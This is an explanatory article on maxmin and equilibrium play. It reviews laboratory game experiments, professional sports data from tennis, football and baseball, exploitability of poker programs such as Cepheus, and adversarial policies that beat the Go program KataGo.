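More subjects leaned towards maxmin than fitted the Nash prediction, but few played maxmin outright. Only 3 of the 30 and 10 of the 56 played safe in more than 90 of the last 100 rounds. The Nash count may also be too high, because in this game naively splitting choices evenly looks the same as equilibrium play.

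Favoring the safe action does not prove maxmin reasoning either. Gambling against this computer gave an even chance of 2 or 0, so a risk-averse subject would play safe without considering the worst-case opponent. The total risk was small, though. A subject in the 2011 experiment who gambled in all 177 rounds against the computer would have earned about $17.70, with a standard deviation of $1.33.

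Caution also does not explain why row players gambled more often than column players. In the 2014 experiment, row players gambled 48 per cent of the time and column players 30 per cent, although both faced the same coin toss. The 2011 experiment had a similar gap. This gap would make sense if subjects expected their opponent to gamble more than half the time, because the row player should then gamble and the column player should play safe. However, neither experiment measured these expectations.

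The zero-sum game, Pursue-Evade, also attracted a good deal of even mixing:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| **Right** | 0, 0 | 2, −2 |

Both players should choose Left two-thirds of the time, which gives the row player 2/3 on average. In the 2011 experiment, the tests rejected this frequency for 6 of the 15 row players and 14 of the 15 column players, and rejected an even split for 8 row players and 7 column players. In the 2014 experiment, column players chose Left 51 per cent of the time, and a row player who always chose Right would have earned 0.98 a round against that average.

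Many subjects were also predictable in another way. In the last 100 rounds of the 2011 experiment, 26 of the 60 failed a test of independence, and 22 of those repeated the same action for too long. Players of the four-card game, by contrast, had mostly switched too often.

### Estimating who follows which strategy

A person's overall frequency of gambling can hide a change of strategy halfway through. Shachat and colleagues therefore fitted a hidden Markov model, which assumes that each subject follows one of a few strategies in any round and occasionally switches to another. The strategies are hidden, but the model infers them, and the chances of switching, from the choices. For the Gamble-Safe game it allowed three strategies: always safe, an even mixture (which is the Nash strategy) and always gamble. These are the estimated long-run shares in per cent, rounded:

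| | Safe (maxmin) | Even mixture (Nash) | Gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011, row players | 8 | 90 | 2 |
| 2011, column players | 41 | 53 | 7 |
| 2014, row players | 20 | 66 | 14 |
| 2014, column players | 53 | 40 | 6 |

The 90 per cent for row players in 2011 seems to contradict the individual tests, which rejected an even mixture for 11 of those 15 people. This is partly because the model included so few strategies. Someone who gambles a third of the time in no particular pattern fits neither "always safe" nor "always gamble", so the model tends to classify that person under the even mixture. The shares are also extrapolations, because a row player who was mixing had an estimated probability of 0.998 of still mixing in the next round, which implies spells of about 500 rounds in a 200-round experiment. When the researchers estimated the mixtures instead of fixing them in advance, the column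 players' "even" mixture in 2011 was clearly below one half. The individual tests are therefore a better guide to how many people leaned which way.

In the Pursue-Evade game, where the Nash mixture differs from an even mixture, the even mixture was more popular. In the long-run estimates from 2011, 41 per cent of row players and 54 per cent of column players used the even mixture, compared with 32 and 10 per cent who used the Nash mixture. The remaining 27 and 36 per cent were in spells of choosing only Left or only Right. Subjects moved in and out of these spells, and nobody kept to a single action for all 177 rounds against the computer.

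### The own-payoff effect

A player's equilibrium mixture depends on the *opponent's* payoffs, not the player's own. Shachat and Swarthout (2008), in *How do people play against Nash opponents in games*, give this as a reason to doubt that people will play such equilibria.

In matching pennies, suppose the row player wins 1 if the coins match and the column player wins 1 if they differ. Raising the row player's prize for matching on heads to 9 makes the game asymmetric. Oddly, the row player still shows heads half the time in the new equilibrium, while the column player shows heads only one time in ten. Real players in the row player's position tend to favor heads, which offers the bigger prize. Shachat and colleagues credit Jack Ochs (1995) and several later experimenters with showing that, in games that are not zero-sum, people's choices depend significantly on the size of their own payoffs.

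Quantal response equilibrium allows for this. It assumes that players choose better actions more often, but not always, and that each correctly anticipates how often the other will err. In the usual version, the probability of an action is proportional to e^(*λ* × expected payoff). With *λ* = 0 the player chooses at random, and a larger *λ* means fewer mistakes. The table applies this version to the guard game with *λ* = 1, chosen only for illustration.

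| Defender's losses (A, B) | Attacker's gains (A, B) | Guard A: Nash | Guard A: quantal response | Attack A: Nash | Attack A: quantal response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1 | 4, 1 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| 4, 1 | 1, 3 | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 9, 1 | 1, 3 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

In Nash equilibrium, an attacker who values A four times as much as B attacks A exactly as often as one who values A a third as much as B. Under quantal response, the second attacker attacks A half as often as the first. When a hit on A becomes more damaging, the defender guards A no more than before in Nash equilibrium, but guards it more under quantal response.

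In *Mixed strategies in an unprofitable game*, Noussair and Willinger (2011) found that play was far from both the Nash equilibrium and maxmin strategies in an unprofitable game with two actions each, but that this theory predicted average choices well. Subjects chose their probabilities directly, so an inability to randomise cannot explain why they deviated from both strategies.

Quantal response equilibrium cannot, however, explain the column players' preference for the safe action in the Gamble-Safe game, because it predicts an even split for every value of *λ*. In a matching pennies experiment where each player had a risky and a safe action, Nash equilibrium and every quantal response equilibrium predicted that players would choose the risky action more often, but subjects chose the safe action more often. Adding risk aversion to the model accounted for this.

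A defender who reacts to changes in their own payoffs can move towards the maxmin strategy or away from it. If the loss from an unguarded hit on A rises from 4 to 9, the natural reaction is to guard A more, and the maxmin strategy also guards A more. If the loss instead stays at 4 but stopping an attack on A starts to earn the defender 3, the natural reaction is the same, but the maxmin probability of guarding A falls from 0.8 to 0.5. Attacks on A now hurt less on average, so the defender can spare more protection for B. People who design rewards for guards or inspectors could easily push them away from the maxmin strategy.

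### Equilibrium as a forecast

To predict an attack, a defender needs a theory that works for the individual opponent. In the 2014 experiment, Shachat and colleagues tested how well theories do this by using each subject's first 100 rounds to forecast the next 100, one choice at a time. The table converts their scores into the average probability (a geometric mean) that each forecast gave to the subject's actual choice. A forecast that always gave the two choices equal probability would score 50 per cent.

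| Forecast | Pursue-Evade, row | Pursue-Evade, column | Gamble-Safe, row | Gamble-Safe, column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 52 | 47 | 50 | 50 |
| Subject's own past frequency | 53 | 52 | 50 | 60 |
| Hidden Markov model with estimated mixtures | 53 | 52 | 51 | 60 |

For column players in the zero-sum game, the equilibrium forecast did worse than a coin toss. The best forecasts were only slightly better, except for column players in the Gamble-Safe game, where a simple record of each player's past choices predicted as well as the more elaborate model. An opponent can play far from equilibrium and still be hard to predict from one round to the next.

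A wrong forecast does not affect a maxmin strategy, but it can cause large losses for a defender who plays the equilibrium strategy, as in the guard game with the 1–3 attacker. The table lists the defender's average loss.

| Share of attacks on A | Equilibrium strategy (guard A 25%) | Maxmin strategy (guard A 80%) | Always guard A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 (equilibrium) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
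| 0.5 (even split) | 1.63 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 (attacker's maxmin) | 2.31 | 0.80 | 0.25 |

When an attacker moves from the equilibrium frequency to an even split, as many laboratory subjects do, the loss of a defender who plays the equilibrium strategy doubles. This can happen even if the attacker is neither hostile nor clever. A defender with good evidence that the attacker splits evenly can do better than maxmin by always guarding A. The risk is fairly small, since this strategy never loses more than 1 on average.

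Shachat and Swarthout conclude from the 2011 data, which they had already analysed in 2008, that auditors are likely to stray from the optimal frequency of checks and so lose money or overspend on monitoring. The experiment supports the claim about straying better than the claim about losses. Its computer opponents never exploited subjects, and every strategy earned a subject the same on average, so straying did not lower their expected earnings. Human opponents are more likely to exploit deviations. In several older experiments that Shachat and colleagues review, people generally managed to exploit a computer that played a fixed non-equilibrium mixture.

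## Records of professional athletes

Professional athletes may come closer to maxmin play than laboratory subjects, who have an hour or two to learn an unfamiliar game. Athletes have years of practice, large sums at stake and opponents who study their habits. Researchers don't know the exact payoffs in a tennis match, so they cannot calculate the equilibrium mixture. Instead they test whether all the actions a player uses win equally often and whether the player's choices are independent.

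### The equal-win-rate test

Walker and Wooders treat each point in tennis as a game with two actions per player. The server aims to the receiver's left or right, and the receiver guesses a side and favours it. They illustrate this with invented but realistic probabilities that the server wins the point:

| | Receiver favours left | Receiver favours right |
|---|---|---|
| **Serve left** | 0.58 | 0.79 |
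| **Serve right** | 0.73 | 0.49 |

If the receiver favours left with probability *θ*, the server wins with probability

- 0.79 − 0.21*θ* by serving left,
- 0.49 + 0.24*θ* by serving right.

At *θ* = 2/3, both equal 0.65, the value of the game. This *θ* is the receiver's maxmin strategy, because with any other the server can win more than 65 per cent of points by serving in one of the two directions. Against a receiver who favours each side half the time, for example, the server wins 68.5 per cent of points when serving left and 61 per cent when serving right.

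A researcher who knows only where each serve went and who won the point can therefore use win rates to test the receiver's mixture, but not the server's. In equilibrium the server serves left with probability 8/15, but a server who always served left would still win 65 per cent of points against this receiver, while guaranteeing only 58 per cent. Testing the server in the same way would require knowing which side the receiver favoured on each point, which match records do not show. The test of independence does apply to the server.

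With more than two actions, equal win rates are weaker evidence. A receiver might equalise the win rates of the serves an opponent uses and still be vulnerable to one the opponent never tries. Kovash and Levitt (2009), in *Professionals Do Not Play Minimax*, point out that in equilibrium unused actions must do no better than those in use, but that researchers can seldom check this because they do not observe what an unused action would have earned.

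### Ten tennis matches

Walker and Wooders recorded the first serves in ten important men's tennis matches played between 1974 and 1997, eight of them tournament finals. The chances of winning a point depend on who is serving and from which side of the court, so each match provides four separate games. The ten matches together provide 40 games and about 3,000 serves.

Servers won 64 per cent of points after serving left and 65 per cent after serving right. Separate tests at the 5 per cent level found significantly different win rates in only one of the 40 games, fewer than the two expected by chance. (Pete Sampras, serving to Andre Agassi from one side of the court in 1995, won 61 per cent of points on the left and 85 per cent on the right.) A joint test of all 40 games gave a *p*-value of 0.85, so the data are consistent with equal win rates. The same tests had clearly rejected equality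 for the subjects in O'Neill's card game.

The servers were less successful at being unpredictable. Five of the 40 sequences failed the runs test, three of them because the server switched sides too often. A joint test also rejected independence (*p* = 0.001). The excess switching was milder than in the card game.

With so few serves, however, the test could fail to detect that a receiver was some way from the maxmin strategy. Walker and Wooders simulated their joint test on the invented game to see how often it would detect a receiver's error. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, later did the same for a smaller error. The table lists the results and the receiver's exploitability.

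| Receiver favours left | Win rate, serving left | Win rate, serving right | Receiver's exploitability | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.664 | 0.634 | 0.014 | 8.5% |
| 50% | 0.685 | 0.610 | 0.035 | 58% |
| 40% | 0.706 | 0.586 | 0.056 | 98% |

The ten matches are therefore good evidence against large errors but not against small ones. Even a perfect receiver fails the test 5 per cent of the time, and one who favoured left 60 per cent of the time would fail only slightly more often. Walker and Wooders picked long matches to get more data, but a match may be long partly because both players are playing well, so this choice may have biased the results in the theory's favour.

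### Penalty kicks

A penalty kick is also close to a game with two or three actions, but a kicker rarely faces the same goalkeeper many times. Combining kicks against different goalkeepers can make the scoring rates for left and right differ even when they are equal against each goalkeeper. Suppose each goalkeeper equalises the kicker's chances on the two sides, so that he scores 90 per cent of the time against a weak goalkeeper and 70 per cent against a strong one, whichever side he chooses. If he takes 100 kicks against each, aiming left 80 times against the weak goalkeeper and 20 times against the strong one, he scores on 86 per cent of his left kicks and 74 per cent of his right kicks overall.

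Chiappori, Levitt and Groseclose (2002) worked out which predictions still hold when data from different opponents are pooled. According to Gauriot and colleagues, the 2002 study covered all 459 penalties taken in the top French and Italian leagues over three years, and modelled both players as choosing between left, centre and right. The data fitted the general predictions, such as kickers choosing the centre more often than goalkeepers do. The direct test of equal scoring rates was less favourable, rejecting equality at the 10 per cent level for five of the 27 kickers with at least five penalties, compared with the 2.7 expected by chance.

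Palacios-Huerta (2003) used 1,417 penalties and focused on 22 kickers and 20 goalkeepers who were each involved in at least 30. He grouped kicks to the centre with kicks to the player's natural side, which left two actions. At the 5 per cent level, the test rejected equal scoring rates for two of the 22 kickers, about as many as would be expected by chance. Levitt and colleagues add that both penalty studies found choices to be independent over time. But Gauriot and colleagues object that Palacios-Huerta's analysis ignores the differences between opponents, and 30 kicks are too few to show much about one player. The test would usually fail to reject equal scoring rates for a kicker whose true rates were 85 per cent on one side and 75 per cent on the other.

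### Pitches and plays

Kovash and Levitt suspected that professionals had passed these tests because the samples were small. They studied two American sports with far more data and found unequal payoffs and predictable choices in both.

Kovash and Levitt analysed 3.1 million baseball pitches from the 2002 to 2006 seasons. They measured outcomes by OPS, a standard batting statistic that combines how often a batter reaches base with how many bases his hits earn. The average OPS was 0.753 when a fastball ended the batter's turn and 0.620 when another pitch did. Part of this gap exists because pitchers throw more fastballs in situations that already favour the batter. Kovash and Levitt therefore compared pitches by the same pitcher to the same batter at the same count of balls and strikes. OPS was still between 0.064 and 0.087 higher for fastballs than for changeups (slower pitches), depending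 on the kind of count.

One study analysed 127,885 American football plays from 2001 to 2005 in which the attacking team chose to run or pass. It valued each play by how much it changed the points the team could expect to gain on its opponent by the end of the half. After controlling for the teams and the state of the game, the study found that a pass was worth about 0.075 points more than a run.

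Kovash and Levitt conclude that pitchers throw too many fastballs and football teams pass too seldom. By the logic of the tennis example, the unequal payoffs also imply that their opponents are making a mistake. If passes do better than runs, defences are guarding too little against the pass, and their mixture guarantees less than it could. The attacking teams err by not taking full advantage of this.

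On average, the mistakes have little effect on scoring. If a football team raised its share of passes from 56 to 70 per cent and defences did not react, it would score about ten more points in a season, or 3 per cent. If a baseball team threw ten percentage points fewer fastballs and batters did not react, it would concede about 15 fewer runs, or 2 per cent. Opponents probably would react, so both figures are upper limits.

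These calculations also depend on measuring what the teams want correctly. A football team that is ahead may prefer to run because this uses up time, and passes lose the ball to the other side more often. But the analysis leaves out the last two minutes of each half, and passing had a larger advantage in the first half than in the second, so protecting a late lead cannot be the whole explanation. In baseball, a fastball might have delayed benefits, such as making the next pitch harder to hit, but Kovash and Levitt estimate that no such benefit comes close to offsetting the gap.

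Players' choices can be shown to be predictable without measuring their success. After a pass, a football team was about ten percentage points less likely to pass again than after a run. The tendency to switch was 14.5 percentage points when the previous play had gone badly and 2.5 when it had gone well. A pitcher who had just thrown a fastball was 4.1 percentage points less likely to throw another, even when Kovash and Levitt compared turns at bat in which the same pitcher had thrown the same batter the same pitches in a different order. They calculate that a football defence that exploited the pattern could concede about one point fewer a game, which would add roughly half a win a season, assuming that knowing the play in advance would halve the yards gained.

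### Half a million serves

Gauriot and colleagues used samples of a similar size from tennis, with 465,262 serves recorded by the ball-tracking system Hawk-Eye in more than 3,000 men's and women's matches between 2005 and 2009. With so many short sequences, one of Walker and Wooders's tests is invalid because it rejects equal win rates even when they are exactly equal, so Gauriot and colleagues developed a new one. The new test uses random numbers to make the rate of false rejections exactly 5 per cent, so its result can change each time it is run on the same data. They ran it 10,000 times on each set of serves and reported how often it rejected equality.

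| Serves | Number | Runs rejecting equal win rates |
|---|---|---|
| Men, first serve | 226,298 | 0.01% |
| Men, second serve | 86,702 | 2.6% |
| Women, first serve | 110,886 | 45% |
| Women, second serve | 41,376 | 16% |

The percentages measure how much the test result depends on the random numbers, not the probability that the theory is wrong. For men, the result is clear. It is also much stronger than the result from ten matches, because in at least 85 per cent of simulations of 7,000 games, the test detected a receiver who favoured left 65 per cent of the time instead of 66.7 per cent. For women's first serves, the result could almost as easily have gone the other way.

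To see whether better players do better on the test of equal win rates, Gauriot and colleagues split first serves at the receivers' median ranking, which was 22nd for men and 17th for women. They used the receiver's ranking because the receiver equalises the win rates. Both groups of men passed. Among women, the higher-ranked receivers passed easily and the lower-ranked ones clearly failed.

The difference by ranking is less secure than the result for men. Lower-ranked women showed nothing unusual on a second test, which does not use random numbers (*p* = 0.77). Gauriot and colleagues attribute this to the second test's low power, and their simulations support that explanation, but the finding still rests on a single test. Also, the fact that one group passed and the other failed does not by itself show that the groups differ.

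The women's first serves fail the test, but the practical effect is small. In the invented game, receivers would produce a similar result if they favoured left 65.3 per cent of the time instead of 66.7. A server who exploited this perfectly would win 65.3 per cent of points instead of 65. Gauriot and colleagues calculate that this would raise the server's chance of winning a three-set match between otherwise equal players from 50 to 51.4 per cent, provided the receiver never adjusted.

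Gauriot and colleagues suggest that faster serves explain why men come closer to equilibrium than women, since errors do more harm against a fast serve. Men's first serves averaged 160 kilometres an hour and women's 135, and men hit unreturnable first serves about twice as often. A man who receives serves badly may never reach the tournaments that use Hawk-Eye, while a woman who does so can make up for it later in the rally. The data do not test this conjecture directly.

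### Predictable servers

Professional tennis players of both sexes switched serve direction more often than random play would produce, women more so than men. Gauriot and colleagues estimate that, among players who serve to each side equally often, men follow a right serve with another right serve 42 per cent of the time and women 34 per cent. Higher-ranked men were less predictable than lower-ranked men, but ranking made no difference among women.

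In the invented game, suppose the receiver knows the server's pattern and always favours the side that does better given the previous serve. A server with the men's pattern then wins about 63 per cent of points, and one with the women's pattern about 61 per cent, compared with the 65 per cent that equilibrium play guarantees. In the worst case, the women's pattern, which a test of win rates alone would miss, loses the server more than ten times as many points as the receivers lose through their unequal win rates.

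However, switching may not be a mistake. Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, argue that one serve can change the odds of the next. Repeating a serve may make it more accurate, or may help the receiver return it. The payoffs then depend on recent serves, and so does the equilibrium mixture. Walker and Wooders assumed that payoffs don't depend on earlier serves. Under that assumption, they could treat each point as a separate game, because winning a point always brings a player closer to winning the match.

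For most of the elite men they studied, including Roger Federer, Rafael Nadal and Novak Djokovic, Anderson and colleagues, by contrast, rejected the hypothesis that all serve directions were equally good. They used volunteers' records of professional matches, included serves at the receiver's body as a third direction, and modelled the whole service game, the series of points in which one player keeps serving. They estimated that the best serving strategy would raise Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Djokovic from 71 to 91.5 per cent.

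Part of this large effect comes from the scoring system, which magnifies small advantages. A server who wins 55 per cent of points instead of 50 wins 62.3 per cent of service games. Even so, if Nadal had the same chance of winning every point, he would have to win about 71 per cent of points instead of 59 to produce this effect. That is a large gain from choosing directions better, and some of it may come from the model, which has 44 parameters for each pair of players, because choosing whichever direction looks best in noisy estimates exaggerates the gain. Anderson and colleagues recognise this problem and report that significant gains remain when they allow for errors in the estimates.

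The gains also assume that the receiver does not change strategy. The best strategy in the model always serves in the same direction in a given situation. Anderson and colleagues do not recommend it, because opponents would learn it, but they also calculate mixed strategies that are harder to detect and still improve on what players do. If the estimates are right, the receivers are exploitable and the servers have failed to notice. In the model that usually fits best, servers try to win the current point but have mistaken beliefs about which serves work.

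### Does the skill transfer?

Athletes who learn to randomise on the field might also do so in a laboratory. Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2008) had professional footballers from Spanish teams and college footballers play two games for money. One had two actions per player and payoffs based on real penalty kicks, and the other was the four-card game. In the four-card game, the professionals chose the cards 39.8, 20.0, 19.8 and 20.4 per cent of the time, almost exactly the equilibrium frequencies. Individual players failed the tests of frequencies no more often than chance would predict, and their choices were close to independent.

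Wooders (2010) reanalysed these data and argued that they are inconsistent with equilibrium. One reason for doubt is that the fit may be too good. Levitt and colleagues note that even if every player followed the theory, averages this close would occur only one time in ten. They also report that every footballer in the two-action game was within five percentage points of the equilibrium frequency. A player who drew at random for 200 rounds would miss by more than that about one time in seven, so some players in any sizeable group should have missed by more. People can stay this close by keeping a rough count and correcting it, but an opponent can learn to anticipate the corrections.

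Levitt and colleagues then looked for the same skill in other professionals. They recruited poker players at the 2006 World Series of Poker, including 11 winners of major titles, and had 32 people from three American professional football clubs play the four-card game. In the two-action game, the equilibrium frequency of red is two-thirds. The poker players chose it 56 per cent of the time, which was further from equilibrium than the students' frequency. In the four-card game, 63 per cent of the footballers in one role and 25 per cent in the other were more than ten percentage points from equilibrium, and one footballer never played a particular card.

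A separate analysis of thousands of online poker hands, cited by Levitt and colleagues, found that when players mixed their actions, those actions earned equal payoffs. So poker players may well randomise competently at the table but fail to do so in an unfamiliar game. The footballers' questionnaire answers support the same explanation. None of the 12 who were asked whether the card game reminded them of another game mentioned penalties. Of the 20 others, who were asked directly about penalties, only five gave a clear yes.

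The two experiments also differed in ways that could explain the disagreement. The American footballers played 75 rounds in each role against teammates in their locker rooms, with no screen to hide the backs of their cards. The Spanish footballers played 200 rounds in a single role against players from other teams, in a university laboratory. Perhaps few of the Americans had much penalty experience to draw on, since 44 per cent of those asked about their penalty strategy said they always did the same thing, such as kicking left. Levitt and colleagues do not know which of these differences mattered, if any did.

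## Computer players in zero-sum games

Unlike a tennis player, a computer player can report the exact probability of each action in every situation, so researchers can try to calculate what its strategy guarantees instead of inferring this from results. Designers of game-playing programs often aim for the maxmin guarantee because it frees them from predicting opponents. Schmid (2021) explains in *Search in Imperfect Information Games* that a player who uses an optimal strategy in a two-player zero-sum game and takes both seats equally often cannot lose on average to anyone. One poker program has come very close to this guarantee, while several others fell far short of it despite beating almost all their opponents.

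### Beating opponents and being hard to beat

Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. One program always plays paper. Another plays each action a third of the time, which is the maxmin strategy. Both enter a tournament against opponents who play rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The paper program wins half its rounds against them and loses a quarter, for an average of 0.25. The maxmin program averages 0, so it finishes behind. But an opponent who always plays scissors would beat the paper program every time, so the paper program's exploitability is 1, the highest possible in this game.

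A match between the two programs would not reveal the difference either, because they would break even. A record of each new version beating the last would not reveal it, either. If successive versions of a program always play rock, then paper, then scissors, then rock again, each wins every round against the one before, but every version has an exploitability of 1.

Davis (2015) makes a case for still considering match results, objecting that exploitability does not capture how likely the worst case is to occur and can correlate poorly with one-on-one performance against a variety of opponents. The objection is fair if opponents are drawn at random, but weaker if they can study the program and search for its weaknesses.

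### How regret minimisation approaches equilibrium

The most successful poker programs of the 2010s learned by playing against copies of themselves, a method called self-play. Their learning rule tracks the player's regret for each action, which is how much more the player would have earned by always taking that action than by playing as it did. In the simplest version, called regret matching, the player chooses each action that has positive regret with probability proportional to that regret.

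The table shows two such players in the zero-sum guard game, starting from even mixtures. The regrets are running totals at the end of each round.

| Round | Probability of guarding A | Probability of attacking A | Defender's regrets (A, B) | Attacker's regrets (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75, −0.75 | 0.75, −0.75 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.75, −4.75 | 0.75, 0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75, −7.5 | 0.5, 1 |
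| 4 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.75, −8.17 | −0.17, 1.33 |

The mixtures vary widely from round to round, but their averages over all rounds approach the equilibrium mixtures. To see why, let *u* be the defender's average payoff, and suppose the defender's average regret per round is at most *r* and the attacker's is at most *s*.

1. No fixed defender strategy would have earned more than *u* + *r* against the attacker's average mixture. The value of the game is therefore at most *u* + *r*.
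2. No fixed attacker strategy would have pushed the defender's average mixture below *u* − *s*. That mixture therefore guarantees at least *u* − *s*.
3. The exploitability of the defender's average mixture is therefore at most *r* + *s*.

Under regret matching, total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Average regret therefore shrinks towards zero, and exploitability with it.

Poker has far too many pure strategies for a program to store a regret for each. Even Leduc hold'em, a toy version with six cards, has more than 10⁸⁶ pure strategies, though it has only 288 decision points. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) instead stores a regret for each action at each decision point. These local regrets limit the regret of the whole strategy, so CFR can minimise overall regret by reducing them separately at each decision point.

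A later variant, CFR+, resets negative regrets to zero. In the guard game, the defender's regret for guarding B is −8.17 at the end of round 4. Under the original rule, the defender does not guard B again until round 14, even though the attacker has been choosing B for many rounds by then. With the reset, the defender guards B again in round 5. Tammelin, Burch and colleagues proved a regret bound for the modified rule in *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em* (2015).

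### A poker game essentially solved

In heads-up limit Texas hold'em, two players each receive two private cards, share up to five public ones, and bet in fixed amounts. The game has 3.19 × 10¹⁴ decision points. In 2015, the developers of the program Cepheus announced that they had essentially solved it. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) describe the work at greater length in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*. They ran CFR+ on 200 computers for 68.5 days, completing 1,579 passes through the whole game.

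A best-response calculation found that the poker program Cepheus has an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced opening bets. An opponent playing the best response would therefore win, on average, about one big blind per thousand hands.

Bowling and colleagues set the threshold for calling the game "essentially solved" at an expected gain of one thousandth of a big blind per hand for an opponent who always makes the best response. They imagined such an opponent playing 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, which is about 61 million hands. Luck contributes a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds per hand, so an opponent with an expected gain of about the threshold amount would still have a one-in-twenty chance of finishing behind.

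The same best-response calculation had already made it possible to check older programs, which had seemed to be converging on optimal play. The table gives losses in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

| Program | Loss to a best response | Loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298 | 27 |
| Polaris 2008 | 235 | 22 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 19 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8 |
| CFR-BR (2012) | 37 | 9 |
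| Cepheus (2014) | 0.986 | 0 |

Polaris narrowly beat professional players in 2008, but a best response would have won 235 thousandths of a big blind per hand from it. Hyperborean 2009 did better against Cepheus than its predecessors did but was much more exploitable. Its designers had solved a simplified game in separate pieces, which allowed more detail but removed any guarantee about its worst-case performance. Even a 100,000-hand match against Cepheus would have had a margin of error of 31 thousandths, too wide to distinguish any program in the table from Cepheus itself.

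Cepheus's near-optimal strategy won an average of 170 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 3.6 million hands against visitors to a public website. Bowling and colleagues ranked the more persistent visitors using half of their hands and measured results on the other half. Cepheus won 225 thousandths per hand from the weakest fifth and 87 from the strongest fifth. A professional commonly hopes to win 50 from a weaker opponent. Unlike the guard game, poker has many actions that lose money against a maxmin strategy.

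### No-limit poker

The result for Cepheus does not extend to no-limit hold'em, in which players can bet any amount up to all their chips. The version used in the annual computer competition has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. Competitors solved a much smaller game that treated similar hands as identical and allowed only a few bet sizes. They then translated the solution back to the full game. An equilibrium strategy for the smaller game guarantees that game's value only against opponents bound by the same simplifications.

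*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) presents a test of the full-game guarantee that takes little computation. The program plays against an opponent called local best response, which has access to the program's betting probabilities. After each bet, the opponent uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that the program holds each of the 1,326 possible private hands. It then picks the action with the highest expected payoff, assuming no more betting will follow. Local best response is a legal poker strategy, so a true best response must win at least as much, and the winnings of local best response are therefore a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

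The top three programs in the 2016 competition finished within 0.024 big blinds per hand of one another. Local best response found weaknesses more than a hundred times that margin in the two programs available for testing.

| Strategy | Loss to local best response, thousandths of a big blind per hand |
|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 4,789 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 4,020 |
| Act1 2016 | 3,302 |
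| Fold every hand | 750 |

These are the highest losses found under several sets of permitted bets. Allowing for sampling error, every program lost at least 3,180, more than four times what a player loses by folding every hand. Slumbot beat Act1 in the competition but lost more in this test. These losses are only lower bounds on exploitability, so they don't show which program is more exploitable.

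Lisý and Bowling attribute most of the losses to the programs' grouping of similar hands, because local best response won heavily even when it used only bet sizes that the programs had almost certainly prepared for. A larger program that distinguished every hand had an exploitability of only 90 against opponents who used the four actions in its simplified game, but local best response won 2,403 from it by choosing other bet sizes.

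That program also shows the limits of the test. When local best response used only the four familiar actions, it lost 536 a hand, even though a true best response would have won 90. Its greedy, one-step planning can therefore miss a weakness. This limit matters when judging later programs such as DeepStack, which recalculates its strategy during play and which Schmid describes as the first to beat professionals at no-limit hold'em. Local best response failed to beat DeepStack when DeepStack's developers tried it. That result is a clear advance on the programs of 2016, but it does not prove that DeepStack's exploitability is small.

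Calculating exact guarantees is still practical mainly for smaller games. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) describes a method from July 2026 that depends on exact best responses, which Li and Huang tested on toy poker and Liar's Dice.

### Adversaries against KataGo

Both players in Go see the whole board, so an optimal strategy needs no randomisation. Go programs have played far better than any human for years. But *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports training adversaries that won more than 97 per cent of their games against KataGo, a leading open-source program, at superhuman settings.

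The adversaries that beat KataGo are otherwise weak Go players. According to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), amateurs beat them easily. KataGo beats the amateurs, so the three form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. In the best-known attack, the cyclic attack, the adversary lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then surrounds the ring. KataGo misjudges the danger until it is too late to save the stones.

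A perfect player who plays each colour equally often would win at least half of all games. KataGo's strategy guarantees a win in at most about 3 per cent of games, so its exploitability, measured in the probability of winning, is at least 0.47. The maximum possible exploitability is 0.5 if perfect players would split their games evenly.

The attack also worked without retraining on other superhuman Go programs, and human experts learned to carry it out unaided. Wang and colleagues found that the core vulnerability persisted even in versions of KataGo trained against the attack.

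*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes a more determined attempt at a defence. It aimed for less than a maxmin guarantee. The program should not make mistakes that humans could easily correct, and an adversary trained with little computing power should not beat it reliably. Go is a favourable setting for this attempt because the programs have more skill than they need, the game is zero-sum, and playing well against ordinary opponents does not conflict with playing well against hostile ones.

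The researchers tried three defences. Two involved further training against attacks, and the third replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. Some defences stopped known attacks, but every defended program was still vulnerable to new cyclic attacks. The failure of the third defence suggests that the convolutional network was not the sole cause of the vulnerability. Researchers do not appear to have published a defence since then that removes it, so as of 2026 superhuman Go programs still lack a comparable worst-case guarantee.

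### Why self-play leaves gaps

CFR+ and KataGo both learn by self-play, but only CFR+ checks every action at every decision point on every pass. The proof that low regret means low exploitability requires checking all of them. If the calculation leaves out an opponent's strategy, the player can have no regret and still do badly against that strategy.

Suppose two copies of a program learn rock-paper-scissors but never try scissors. Without scissors, paper never loses, so both copies settle on paper. Neither could gain by switching to rock, so their training results look like an equilibrium. But an opponent who plays scissors will beat them every round. Go programs explore much more, but they can visit only a tiny fraction of the possible positions, and their search concentrates on moves that already look promising.

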